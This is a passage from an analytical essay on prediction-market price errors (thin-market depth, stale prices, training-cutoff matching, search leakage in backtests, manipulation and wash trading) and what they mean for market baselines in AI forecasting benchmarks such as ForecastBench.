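The parameter b sets the market's depth. With b = 100, moving the price from 0.30 to 0.45 costs $24.12. With b = 1,000, the same $24.12 moves it only to 0.317. If q is 0.30 and the buyer is mistaken, the squared market error is 0.0225 in the first market and 0.0003 in the second. A large b limits how far one uninformed bet can move the price, but it also makes correcting a wrong price more expensive.

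In *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017), Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues divide the error of a market where a formula sets the price into three parts. Sampling error arises because a limited number of traders have imperfect estimates. If the estimates are independent, having four times as many traders roughly halves this error. Convergence error arises because the price may still be moving when someone reads it. Market-maker bias arises because the formula moves the price against traders as they trade, and because traders limit their risk by stopping before the price reaches their belief.

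In their model of a yes/no market, the price settles at a weighted average of the opening price and the traders' beliefs, with each probability p converted to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The opening price has weight b, and each trader's belief has a weight equal to that trader's risk tolerance, which acts like a budget. Suppose a market opens at 50% with b = 100, and ten traders, each with a tolerance of 10, believe the chance is 10%. The opening price and the traders then have equal weight, so the price stops at 25%. With ninety such traders, it reaches 12%.

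Dudík and colleagues simulated ten traders and found that a larger b gave lower error early on, while a smaller b was better after many trades. With a small b, each trade swings the price towards one person's opinion, and averaging those opinions takes many trades. With a large b, the price stays close to where it opened. A thin market does poorly either way, and whoever sets b has to guess the turnout in advance.

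### Manifold's formula and the opening price

Manifold's yes/no markets use a different formula. In a market that opens at 50%, it keeps the product of the pool's YES and NO holdings constant. *Designing Prediction Markets* derives this rule from the requirement that the price of a share equal the quoted probability. With 100 shares of each in the pool, moving the price by one point near 50% costs about 2 units of play money, the same as under the logarithmic rule with b = 100. Larger moves cost more on Manifold. Moving from 50% to 90% costs 200 units, compared with 161 under the logarithmic rule, and moving from 50% to 99% costs 895, compared with 391.

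Lowering a long shot from 3% to 1% on Manifold costs 426 units, and the bettor's profit is only 7.5 units if the event does not happen. Few users will tie up that much for a return of under 2%, so the price can stay at 3% even if every visitor thinks 1% is right.

The opening probability comes from the question's creator. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* explains that this number becomes the weight w in the formula, which holds YESʷ × NO¹⁻ʷ constant. The quoted probability is

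w × NO / (w × NO + (1 − w) × YES),

so a new pool with 100 shares of each quotes w. Before anyone bets, the price is one person's guess, and the creator need not risk anything on it beyond the fee for opening the market. The guide advises users who want to add liquidity to check first that the price is roughly right, because extra liquidity makes a wrong price harder to move too.

### Random error and bias

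The expected squared error of a market price is the square of its bias (the average error) plus the variance of the error. A price that is always 5 points too high adds 0.0025 to the Brier score, and so does a price that is 5 points too high or too low at random. Random errors cancel in the average price across many questions, but not in the Brier score, because squaring removes their signs. Adding questions therefore gives a more precise estimate of the noise but does not reduce it.

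In a calibration check, random error makes a market look overconfident, while a bias towards 50% makes it look underconfident. Suppose a thin market prices a hundred fair coin tosses, half at 40% and half at 60%, with no relation to the results. The average price is right, but only about half of the events priced at 60% happen, so the market looks overconfident. The two kinds of error can offset each other, so a thin market can look well calibrated even though both worsen its Brier score.

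The difference between bias and noise also affects what a positive edge means. If a market's prices are always 5 points too high, a forecaster can beat it by lowering every price by 5 points, without knowing anything about the events. If the errors are random, the forecaster has to work out which prices are too high and which are too low.

#### Interest on long-dated contracts

If savings earn 5% a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth about $0.95 today. Nobody gains by paying more, so the price of a certain event can imply a probability of only 95%. The price of an impossible event can likewise stay at about 5%, because betting against it means paying $0.95 now for $1 next year.

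The effect is lopsided for events in between, because a bet on an unlikely event needs less money than a bet against it. Suppose the true chance is 20% and the contract resolves in a year. Buying YES beats a 5% return only if the price is below $0.190, while buying NO beats it only if the YES price is above $0.238. The price can therefore drift about 1 point too low but nearly 4 points too high. The reverse holds for an event with an 80% chance, so in both cases the price is biased towards 50%.

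Estimates of the bias in long-dated markets differ. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, puts the theoretical bias at about 6 points and cites Page and Clemen, who found 4.7 to 10.9 points on the exchange Intrade. To separate this bias from the greater difficulty of forecasting long-dated questions, Maresca simulated markets in which language models traded on events with known probabilities. Extending the horizon from four days to two years added only 0.72 points of bias.

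In the simulation, paying interest on positions removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. Kalshi has paid such interest since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. Language models may trade more rationally than people, as Maresca acknowledges, so the simulation may understate the bias on real exchanges. Real traders can also compare an exchange's interest with stock market returns rather than with a savings account. This matters for ForecastBench's longest-dated market questions.

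#### Long shots, fees and hedging

Prices cannot fall below zero, so errors on very unlikely events are mostly upward. If an event has a 0.5% chance, its price can be only half a point too low but several points too high. For example, a single ask of $0.04 with no bid produces a midpoint of 2%, four times the true chance. Interest and the poor return on betting against long shots add to this bias.

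Fees do not necessarily bias the price. An older Manifold schedule charged 10% of the bet times one minus the probability of the side being bet on, which is 0.1 × p × (1 − p) per share for both YES and NO, where p is the market probability. At 50%, a small bet was profitable only if the price was more than 2.5 points wrong, and at 10% the threshold was 0.9 points. Such a fee discourages traders from correcting small errors in either direction, so away from the extremes it adds noise rather than bias.

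Some traders buy for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of someone who owns Bitcoin and buys a contract that pays if its price falls. Such a buyer may knowingly pay more than the contract is worth, as people do for insurance. In a deep market, others will sell to the buyer at close to the fair price, but in a thin market the buyer's order sets the price.

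#### Prices soon after opening

A forum post, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, found that Manifold's prices three days after opening were about 8 points too high on average and clustered around 50%. The excess shrank to 6 points halfway through a market's life and to 1 point three days before resolution. On 6,082 questions about 2024 New Year's resolutions, 16% of which resolved yes, the early prices had a Brier score 28% worse than a constant forecast of 16%.

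This evidence is weak because the author removed markets that turned out to last less than a week or attract fewer than three traders, which nobody could have known on the third day. Markets that resolve within a week may often do so because the event happened early, and dropping them would exaggerate the bias. When a reader pointed out this use of later information, the author agreed and planned to withdraw the post. Its results fit what the formulas predict for opening prices in markets with few traders, but they do not establish how large the bias is.

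### Recovering beliefs from a sparse order book

Hassoun tries to extract more information from a sparse order book than its midpoint provides. The method assumes that traders' beliefs follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It also assumes that people whose beliefs are close to the midpoint rarely post orders because they see little to gain, so the visible orders underrepresent those beliefs. Hassoun multiplies the belief curve by a filter that is zero at the midpoint and rises away from it, and fits both to the prices and sizes of the visible orders. The fitted belief curve, without the filter, is the estimate of what all traders think.

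Hassoun applied this to 100 snapshots of the Polymarket book during a basketball playoff game between the New York Knicks and the Boston Celtics in May 2025. The averages inferred from the orders helped predict the midpoint's next moves, with p-values of about 0.02. The test covered only one game, and its market was busy rather than thin. Hassoun did not score the estimates against outcomes, so there is no evidence that they make a better baseline than the midpoint.

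The method also treats an order's price as the trader's estimate of the probability, but someone who bids $0.30 presumably thinks the chance is above 30%, since otherwise they would not expect to profit. In Hassoun's example of a sparse book, buyers want 3,300 contracts and sellers offer 2,500, which suggests upward pressure on the price. Yet the average order price, weighted by size, is $0.47, below the midpoint of $0.50, because the low bids pull it down. Hassoun acknowledges that orders from market makers, who quote both sides to earn the spread, also distort the estimate.

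For automated market makers, Hassoun instead assumes that each trade moves the log-odds of the price a fraction κ of the way towards the trader's belief. If κ is 0.5 and a trade moves the price from 50% to 60%, the trader's belief was about 69%. κ is hard to estimate, since a price can move slowly either because traders are cautious or because their beliefs change slowly. Hassoun's estimates come from Polymarket, which the chapter treats as an automated market maker although it runs on an order book, so they describe how quickly prices move rather than how an automated market maker's formula behaves.

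### Whether mispricing attracts informed traders

Thin markets probably don't stay wrong, because a mispriced contract offers a chance to profit and a single informed person can correct it. Hanson notes that under a market scoring rule, anyone whose belief differs from the price expects to profit by changing it, which is not true of ordinary betting markets. Maresca cites laboratory and field studies in which a small group of "marginal traders" corrected everyone else's mistakes. On this view, the number of traders matters less than whether one of them is well informed.

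The size of the reward weakens the argument. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, a trader who corrects a price from 0.375 to the true 0.30 risks $22.31 for an expected profit of $1.24. Correcting a price of 0.32 has an expected profit of 9 cents. For small errors the expected profit is approximately

b × e² / (2 × q × (1 − q)),

so it grows in proportion to b, and halving the error cuts it to a quarter. Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* makes the same point to users: more liquidity leaves more room for profit and a stronger incentive to bet.

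Finding the right probability costs something too, if only time. If it costs c, a trader who cares only about expected profit will leave alone any error smaller than about

√(2 × c × q × (1 − q) / b).

With q = 0.30 and c = $5, that is about 14 percentage points when b is 100 and 1.4 points when b is 10,000. Order books have a similar limit, because a trader can profit only on the contracts that others are willing to trade. If q is 0.30 and someone bids $0.45 for 20 contracts, selling to them earns an expected $3, which is less than the $5 the research costs.

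The cost of research may be falling. If an AI agent could estimate the probability for ten cents, the error left uncorrected at b = 100 would shrink to about 2 points, provided someone ran the agent on that market and gave it money to trade. Risk, fees and forgone interest would still deter traders from correcting some errors, especially in markets that resolve years from now.

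## Stale prices and mismatched information

A price can be wrong simply because it is old. Suppose the best estimate of an event's probability is 30%, and then news raises it to 60%. If the forecaster has read the news and the price doesn't reflect it, the forecaster's expected edge is 0.30², or 0.09, which is about four times the edge of the leading system on ForecastBench's market questions. If the price reflects the news and the forecaster hasn't read it, the market has the same expected edge over the forecaster. The table shows how such mismatches arise.

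| Situation | Price | Forecast | Expected edge | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has traded since the news | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.09 | Forecaster |
| The benchmark stored the price before the news, and the market has since moved | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.09 | Forecaster |
| The price is later than the model's information | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.09 | Market |
| The event has happened, the market is still open, and only traders know | 0.97 | 0.60 | −0.16 | Market |
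| The event has happened, the market is still open, and only the model knows | 0.60 | 0.97 | +0.16 | Forecaster |

Copying the price again fixes an out-of-date copy, but it doesn't help when nobody has traded, because the price will be the same. A long gap since the last trade doesn't prove that the price is stale, though. A market on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 can go weeks without a trade because nothing relevant has happened.

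*AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a market that kept up with the news. On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after July 4. The price of a contract on its release by the end of the year jumped to between 95% and 99%, and the market resolved yes on July 22. A benchmark that included this question during those almost four weeks, when the answer was nearly settled, would mostly have tested whether a model could find the announcement. A model that found it would have roughly tied with this market, but would have done much better than a market where nobody had traded since before the announcement.

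### What an old price costs

Call a price efficient if it equals the best probability that the evidence allows at that moment. Let m₀ be an older price, m₁ a newer one, and o the outcome. Then

(m₀ − o)² = (m₁ − o)² + (m₁ − m₀)² + 2 × (m₀ − m₁) × (m₁ − o).

If m₁ is efficient, the difference m₁ − o averages zero whatever the two prices are, so the last term vanishes on average. This leaves

older price's Brier score − newer price's Brier score = average of (m₁ − m₀)².

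Suppose a price is 0.30, and tomorrow's news is equally likely to move it to 0.20 or 0.40. Today's price has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Tomorrow's price will have an expected score of 0.16 or 0.24, which averages 0.20. The difference is 0.01, the square of the 0.10 move.

Dominus's comparison of two ForecastBench prices can be used with the identity to estimate how far prices move. The freeze value had a Brier score of 0.0843, which was 0.0076 worse than the score of the due-date price ten days later. That difference implies a root-mean-square move of about 9 percentage points, a measure that gives large moves extra weight. If the half of market questions priced within five points of 0 or 1 did not move, the root-mean-square move on the rest was about 12 points. The same difference could also come from 1% of questions moving by 87 points while the others did not move.

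A forecaster who knows only what the older price reflected will score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price on average, even if they use that information as well as possible. That gap is about a third of the leading system's edge. If the institute used the older price as its baseline instead, anyone could gain 0.0076 by submitting the current price, without doing any forecasting.

The assumption of efficiency fails in thin markets. In the previous section's order book, the last trade jumps between $0.30 and $0.45 without any news, so two readings ten days apart differ by 15 points half of the time. The average squared move is 0.0113, but the two readings are equally accurate. More generally, if each price has an independent random error, the average squared move exceeds the difference in Brier scores by twice the newer price's mean squared error.

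A researcher could therefore estimate the noise in ForecastBench's prices from its public data, which contain both prices. They could calculate the average squared move between the two, subtract 0.0076, and halve the remainder. The estimate would be rough, because the difference in Brier scores partly reflects chance. It would also miss any error that stays in the price for all ten days, as errors are likely to do in a market that nobody visits.

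### Prices matched to a training cutoff

A model without web access knows little about events after its training cutoff, when its training data end, so comparing its forecast with a later price favours the market. Douven (2026) tried to remove that advantage in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. Fifteen language models gave probabilities on 208 Manifold questions that resolved between June 2024 and March 2026, each with at least 75 traders. The models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, against 0.098 for the closing price.

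For each model, Douven then looked up the last market price recorded on or before its training cutoff. These matched prices were much less accurate than the closing prices. Their Brier score was 0.132 for the latest cutoff, August 2025, and 0.230 for the earliest, March 2023, which is little better than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%. Every model still did worse than its matched price, with Brier scores 1.61 to 2.64 times as high.

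Some markets had no bets by the cutoff or did not yet exist. For these, Douven used the creator's opening probability, which is 0.5 by default. This affected about 26% of the questions for the four models with the earliest cutoffs and 6.3% at the August 2025 cutoff. The substitution could favour either the market or the models. A creator who opened a market after the cutoff may have known later news, as Douven points out, but an uninformed default of 0.5 is easy to beat. When Douven dropped every question whose price had not moved by the cutoff, the market still beat every model. Its advantage over the model with the earliest cutoff shrank from a factor of 1.80 to 1.50, which suggests that the creators' later knowledge had helped the market more than the defaults had hurt it.

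A larger problem is that 156 of the 208 questions had already resolved by the latest training cutoff, that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For those questions, the last price before the cutoff is the closing price, and the model may have seen the answers in its training data. It picked the right side on 70% of them, compared with 44% of the other 52. Only those 52 allow a comparison between a forecast and a price for an event still in the future.

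If closing prices were as accurate on the 156 questions as on the whole set, the matched prices on the other 52 had a Brier score of roughly 0.23. Douven also assembled 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, and the models' average forecast scored 0.313 on them. The two sets only partly overlap, but on these figures the market's score is better by a factor of about 1.3, compared with the factor of two that Douven reports.

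Matching also depends on the stated cutoff being correct. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15 of that year. They concede that it might have guessed the date, because in October the press had discussed a possible meeting. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead. *AIA Forecaster* gives the cutoff of OpenAI's o3 as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another, but both dates fall before its test questions begin.

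### How models and markets absorb news

Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on Kalshi's markets, instead uses a search agent to collect current news and a program to copy the market's prices at the same scheduled time, then gives both to every model (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). Each new forecast is made halfway between the previous one and the market's close, so a model that first answers 16 days ahead answers again at 8, 4 and 2 days, down to a minimum gap.

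Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when the event was far off. The models and the market all became more accurate as resolution approached, but the market improved faster and was the most accurate in the final hours. Yang and colleagues attribute the models' early lead to their broad prior knowledge and ability to reason from noisy evidence, and the market's late lead to how quickly traders respond to breaking news.

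Thin early trading could produce the same pattern. If few people have traded in a new market, its error e is large, and so is a forecaster's expected edge, e² − d². The edge then shrinks as traders arrive, even if the model's error d stays the same. The models also had the market's price in their prompts, so an early lead may partly reflect their ability to correct a poor price, which is easier than forecasting from nothing. Sorting forecasts by the time left before resolution cannot separate these explanations, but also sorting them by liquidity might.

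In the final hours, the comparison favours the market for a different reason. About 76% of the events are sports, and some of these markets stay open during the game. A trader watching the game knows the score, while the model has only what the search agent found earlier. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude forecasts made within three hours of resolution. This rule works for a basketball game, but it would not have removed the Grok 4 question, which was nearly settled weeks before it resolved.

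A price copied at the right moment can still be stale. Prophet Arena's snapshot contains the last trade price and the current asking prices for YES and NO, and in a quiet market the last trade may be days old.

### Leakage in backtests

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so researchers often run backtests. They take questions that have already resolved, try to restrict the model to information from before a chosen date, and compare its forecast with the market price on that date. If the restriction fails, the model has access to later information that the price could not reflect.

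Suppose a model is as accurate as the market, except on a randomly chosen share λ of the questions, where it finds the answer. Its Brier score on those questions is zero, so its average edge over the market is λ times the market's Brier score. If the market scores 0.10, finding the answers to 17% of the questions produces an edge of 0.017, about the same as the superforecasters' edge on ForecastBench.

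Some questions leak their answers through their dates. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question is being scored in 2025, the answer must be no, and a model that knows the date of the backtest can work this out. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another had resolved early in this way.

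Web search is a bigger source of leaks. Search engines can restrict results by date, but they usually return the current version of a page. When Bridgewater's researchers asked a search service about the stock of Tapestry, a fashion company, with a cutoff of July 21, 2024, the answer quoted the price on July 23, 2025, from a live display on a financial site. Search rankings can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to dates before 2020, and pages about US politics appeared near the top, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021.

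*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked date-filtered search results for later information, using 393 resolved questions with Google and 389 with DuckDuckGo. At least one page contained major later information for 71% of the Google questions and 81% of the DuckDuckGo ones, and pages directly revealed the answer for 41% and 55%, respectively. A forecasting model had a Brier score of 0.24 with leak-free Google documents, barely better than guessing, and 0.10 with documents that had strong leaks, which is as good as the scores of many market prices.

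#### Leak rates in filtered systems

Filtering reduces leaks but does not eliminate them. Bridgewater's researchers used a language model to flag search responses that implied knowledge from after the cutoff. It flagged 236 of 4,411 responses, or 5.35%. The researchers checked 502 of the responses by hand and found that only 16 of the 81 flagged responses in that sample were real leaks and that the model had missed nine others. Correcting for both kinds of mistake gives about 73 leaks, or 1.65%.

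*OracleProto* (2026), a framework for backtesting with a time filter on search results, reports a similar leak rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 137 leaks in 10,000 results that had passed the filter. Human reviewers confirmed all of them and found none in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results. That sample is still consistent with a leak rate of up to about 0.3% among unflagged results, so the true total could be near 1.7% instead of the reported 1.37%.

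Both rates are per search result, so the share of affected questions can be much higher. Bridgewater's system runs ten agents on each question. If each agent searched five times and leaks occurred at random, a 1.65% rate would mean that 56% of questions had at least one leak. The real share is probably lower because leaks cluster on certain pages, such as weather histories, stock charts and chess players' Wikipedia entries.

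Bridgewater tested whether the leaks affected its forecasting score. Removing every flagged response raised the system's Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 0.5 on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. Both changes are small, but the second test is not quite a worst case, despite its label, because one leaked result can give away an answer and the judge missed about a third of the real leaks in the manual check.

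The leak rate also depends on the model. OpenAI's open-weight model OSS-120b scored 0.1076 on Bridgewater's set of liquid markets, better than the market price at 0.1106. The researchers then found that 17.09% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions, and rejected the result. If the 17.09% counts the judge's raw flags, the comparable rate in the main audit is 5.35%. Either way, an audit of one model is weak evidence about the leak rate of another that searches differently.

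#### Frozen archives

A fixed copy of past documents prevents pages from changing after the cutoff. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. It let models read only what users had posted before the chosen date, and scored each forecast against both the outcome and the Polymarket price on that date.

Although the dates match, traders could read everything, while the models had only 20 Reddit forums, which favours the market. The choice of questions favours the models, because it depended on the outcomes, and that leaks information into the test even when no document does. Ye and colleagues kept only markets where a language model judged that earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the outcome that actually occurred. They then balanced the set to 106 yes and 110 no outcomes, although 83% of the original markets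 had resolved no. Prices that were well calibrated on the original markets would therefore be too low on average in the balanced set, and a model could gain an edge just by guessing yes more often.

### What live testing cures

A live test uses only questions that haven't resolved yet, so answers can't leak and the choice of questions can't depend on the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard.

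Bridgewater ran such a test from August 15 to 21, 2025. Each night, its researchers drew 250 questions from about 1,500 open markets that had passed a liquidity filter. They withheld market prices and blocked the main prediction market sites. By August 26, only 64 of the markets had closed, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market price. Markets that close early can also include too many yes outcomes, because a contract on whether something will happen by December closes in August only if it has already happened.

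Live testing does not correct for prices that nobody has updated or markets that are settled but still open. Testers may also collect forecasts some time after copying the price, which gives the forecaster an unearned advantage that can be calculated from the squared-move identity. Successive moves of an efficient price are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up over time. If ForecastBench's 0.0076 over ten days came from news arriving at a steady rate, the advantage would be about 0.0008 for a one-day delay and about 0.00003 for a one-hour delay.

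## Manipulated prices and fake trading volume

A price can also be wrong because someone deliberately distorted it. The word manipulation covers three acts, each of which affects an AI forecaster's score differently. Moving the price means trading to change it, which increases the market's error and makes the market easier to beat. Faking volume means trading with oneself so that a thin market looks busy, which can get it past a benchmark's filter. Influencing the event means changing the outcome that the contract pays on, even if the price was a good estimate until then. For example, a company executive who holds a contract on whether a certain word will come up in an earnings call can say the word.

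### Who gains from a wrong price

Most known attempts to move a price had political motives. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied attacks on the exchange TradeSports during the 2004 US election. On October 15, one trader's sales took the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54% to 10% in three minutes. The attack took only about $20,000, of which the trader would have lost more than a tenth by buying the contracts back immediately. It got wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal cost about $200,000.

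Publicity matters because people act on prices. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that donors, journalists and party figures treat a visible price as a shared reference point and respond to it much more than voters do. After the June 2024 presidential debate, Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day. Nechepurenko claims only that the price became one of the things people were reacting to, not that the market caused the panic in Biden's party.

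Entrants in a forecasting benchmark also have a motive to manipulate prices. ForecastBench's Tournament board counts the market's error as difficulty, so if someone pushed an accurate price from 0.30 to 0.375 shortly before the institute recorded it, the expected edge of everyone who answered that question would rise by 0.0056. This would help the entrant against the market and against forecasters who answered other questions. Rivals who answered the same questions would gain the same amount, so the entrant would have no advantage over them unless they looked up the current price and relied on it.

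The 2024 rule scored open questions against the latest market price, which gave entrants a different incentive to manipulate prices. An entrant who had forecast 0.375 could erase a provisional penalty of 0.0056 by moving the price from 0.30 to 0.375.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reviews real manipulation attempts, all of which concern elections and none of which involves a benchmark. This is weak evidence that no one has manipulated a market to influence a benchmark, because a trade that moves the price a few points in a small market looks like an ordinary bet.

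### What a push costs

Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, moving a price from 0.30 to 0.375 costs about 11 units up front in a thin market with depth parameter b = 100, and 1,133 units in a deep one with b = 10,000. If the true chance is 30%, the manipulator gets most of this back on average, so the expected loss is 1.24 units in the thin market and 124 in the deep one.

Changing a benchmark's result takes many such pushes, however. In August 2026 the leading system's edge on ForecastBench's market questions was 0.0047 larger than the superforecasters'. To create a gap of that size, an entrant would have to move about 84% of the prices by 7.5 points each, or 209 markets in a round with 250 market questions, assuming that the prices were accurate to begin with. If all of those markets were as thin as b = 100, the entrant would stake about 2,370 units and expect to lose about 259. The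 sums are small, but the institute publishes its questions only on the due date, which leaves less than a day for 209 conspicuous trades. Moving a handful of prices to support a claim about a small private test would be much easier.

### Experiments on real markets

Rhode and Strumpf found that markets recovered quickly from attacks. Bush's price was statistically back to normal three minutes after the October attack ended. An earlier attack, on September 13, lowered his price by 13 points over fourteen minutes, and the effect was detectable for about 45 minutes after. They also found that prices returned to near their earlier levels within days in New York's election betting markets between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly on their own candidates.

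They then made their own attacks on the Iowa Electronic Market's 2000 presidential markets, placing random investments that added up to about 2% of all trading. Iowa ran two markets on the same race, so when they attacked only one, the other served as a control. Prices usually returned to their starting level within a few hours, and the control market did not move much.

All of these markets were about prominent elections, on which traders had plenty of outside information. The 2004 market alone attracted more than $15 million in trading. Even in such markets, a quick recovery helps only those who read the price afterward. A program that copied Bush's price at the lowest point of the October attack would have recorded an error of 44 points. A manipulator who knew when the program ran would need to hold the price down for only a minute.

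Rasooly and Rozzi tested many more markets, but much smaller ones. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bet on YES in one group until the price had risen by 5 points, bet on NO in another until it had fallen by 5 points, and left the third alone. The bets created a gap of about 10 points between the first two groups. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. Excluding markets that had already resolved, the gap at 60 days was 5.9 points.

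At the time, 100 units of Manifold's play money cost $1. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market whose price would have cost more than 200 units to move, so moving a price never cost them more than $2.

Some markets resisted better than others. The table shows the gap that remained after a week in different kinds of markets.

| Characteristic | Gap in markets with more of it (points) | Gap in markets with less of it (points) | p-value of the difference |
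|---|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the past 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.096 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| Lifetime volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

With five comparisons, a single p-value below 0.05 could be luck, but all five differences are in the expected direction. Recent trading distinguished the markets best and lifetime volume worst, consistent with the earlier point that lifetime volume measures past activity. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, prices recovered only 37% of the push within a week.

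Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, where a price push would probably last longer, and markets too deep to move with 200 units. Their result therefore applies to fairly thin markets, but not the thinnest.

A follow-up used 110 Manifold markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars at about one to one. This time the researchers moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank again but remained on each of the six days with complete data, after which Manifold closed these markets. Recovery looked faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

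After 60 days, about 2.8 points of the average 5-point push remained. Such a push would add 0.0008 to the market baseline's expected Brier score if every market recovered equally, or 0.0014 if some markets recovered fully and the rest not at all. Both figures are small next to the leading system's edge of 0.0220, so a single modest push in every market would not account for an AI system's lead.

### When correcting traders come, and when they don't

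The classic defence of prediction markets is that manipulators create profits for better-informed traders. Someone who buys at 0.375 when the chance is 30% loses money on average, which attracts traders who know better. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a manipulator who wants the price near a target that the other traders don't know. Those traders correctly anticipate the manipulation on average, so the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target lets informed traders earn more, so more people become informed, and the price can end up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

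Laboratory results on whether manipulation distorts prices are mixed. In Hanson, Oprea and Porter's (2006) experimental markets, prices stayed accurate because other traders anticipated the manipulators' biased orders and discounted them. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) report experimental evidence against the view that markets resist manipulation.

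The model works only if there are informed traders, or people who could become informed, and a prize worth their time. Under the logarithmic rule, the prize equals the manipulator's expected loss. In the thin market that is 1.24 units, so the price is cheap to manipulate, but correcting it earns too little to pay for the research. In the deep market it is 124 units, which might attract many people.

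Correction can also fail when traders are present, because they may believe the manipulated price. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market in which eleven traders, each with 100 units of wealth, bet against an automated market maker holding 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares. After a 5-point push, the price moved only about 40% of the way back, because the traders were few, cautious and had little money. With 61 traders, the recovery was faster and more complete. When the traders instead adopted the market price as their own belief, the price did not recover at all.

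A small price move looks like somebody's honest opinion, but a collapse with no news attracts attention. This may explain why a push of 5 points lasted for two months on Manifold while one of 44 points lasted for minutes on TradeSports. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes persist less than moderate ones for the same reason, although they tested only one size in each experiment. If they are right, manipulation that nobody notices distorts a market baseline the most.

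A quick price reversal does not prove manipulation, because ordinary excitement can also cause one. Nechepurenko cites trade data showing that the price of a Donald Trump victory on Polymarket jumped 11 points after the June 2024 debate and was only 2 points above its starting level four hours later. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had participants act as managers and make decisions using market prices. Those who suspected manipulation trusted the prices less and made worse decisions, even when no manipulator was present.

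### Wash trading

Wash trading means buying and selling without taking a real position, typically between accounts that one person controls. US law prohibits it. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about a quarter of Polymarket's trading was wash trading, which is the Columbia University figure that Fortune reported. The paper analyses 67.7 million trades made by 1.33 million wallets between November 2022 and October 2025.

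Honest traders also open and close positions quickly, so that habit alone proves little. Sirolly and colleagues looked for wallets that do so mostly with one another. Each wallet starts with a score between 0 and 1, the share of its volume in markets where it closed out its position. The method then repeatedly replaces the score with

½ × (starting score + average score of its trading partners, weighted by volume)

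until the numbers settle. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. A market maker that always closes its positions but deals with ordinary users, whose scores average 0.2, ends up at 0.6. The method flags a trade when both wallets exceed a threshold, which it sets separately for each market at 0.8 or higher.

"Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading" flagged 24.2% of all contracts ever traded on Polymarket as likely wash trading. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at about 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October 2025. Over the whole period, the share was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

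Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check the method against, and Sirolly and colleagues call their figures estimates. They tested it on groups of wallets that they had linked by other means, such as direct transfers of money and similar names. It caught nearly all the internal trading in most groups but missed one group of 1,816 wallets entirely. It also found no wash trading in the largest markets on the 2024 presidential election, where the research firm Chaos Labs had put the share of wash trading at around a third.

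Dubach's estimate is much lower. In 600 markets, the median share of suspicious trading was 0.97%, and the highest was 22.2%. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Dubach flagged only wallets that traded with themselves or immediately reversed a trade with the same partner, and describes the result as a lower bound. The median is also a poor guide to the total because wash trading is concentrated. Sirolly and colleagues found it in fewer than 10% of markets, so their median market had none. Among the 50 largest markets, most had a wash trading share either over 90% or under 10%.

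#### How fake volume defeats a filter

Creating volume takes little money because traders can reuse the same money many times. In one market on US job growth, a wallet bought 95 NO contracts at about $0.985 each. Sixteen wallets sold these contracts to one another in a chain of 985 trades in less than a day. About $94 of capital produced roughly $92,000 of recorded volume, more than nine times what a $10,000 volume filter requires.

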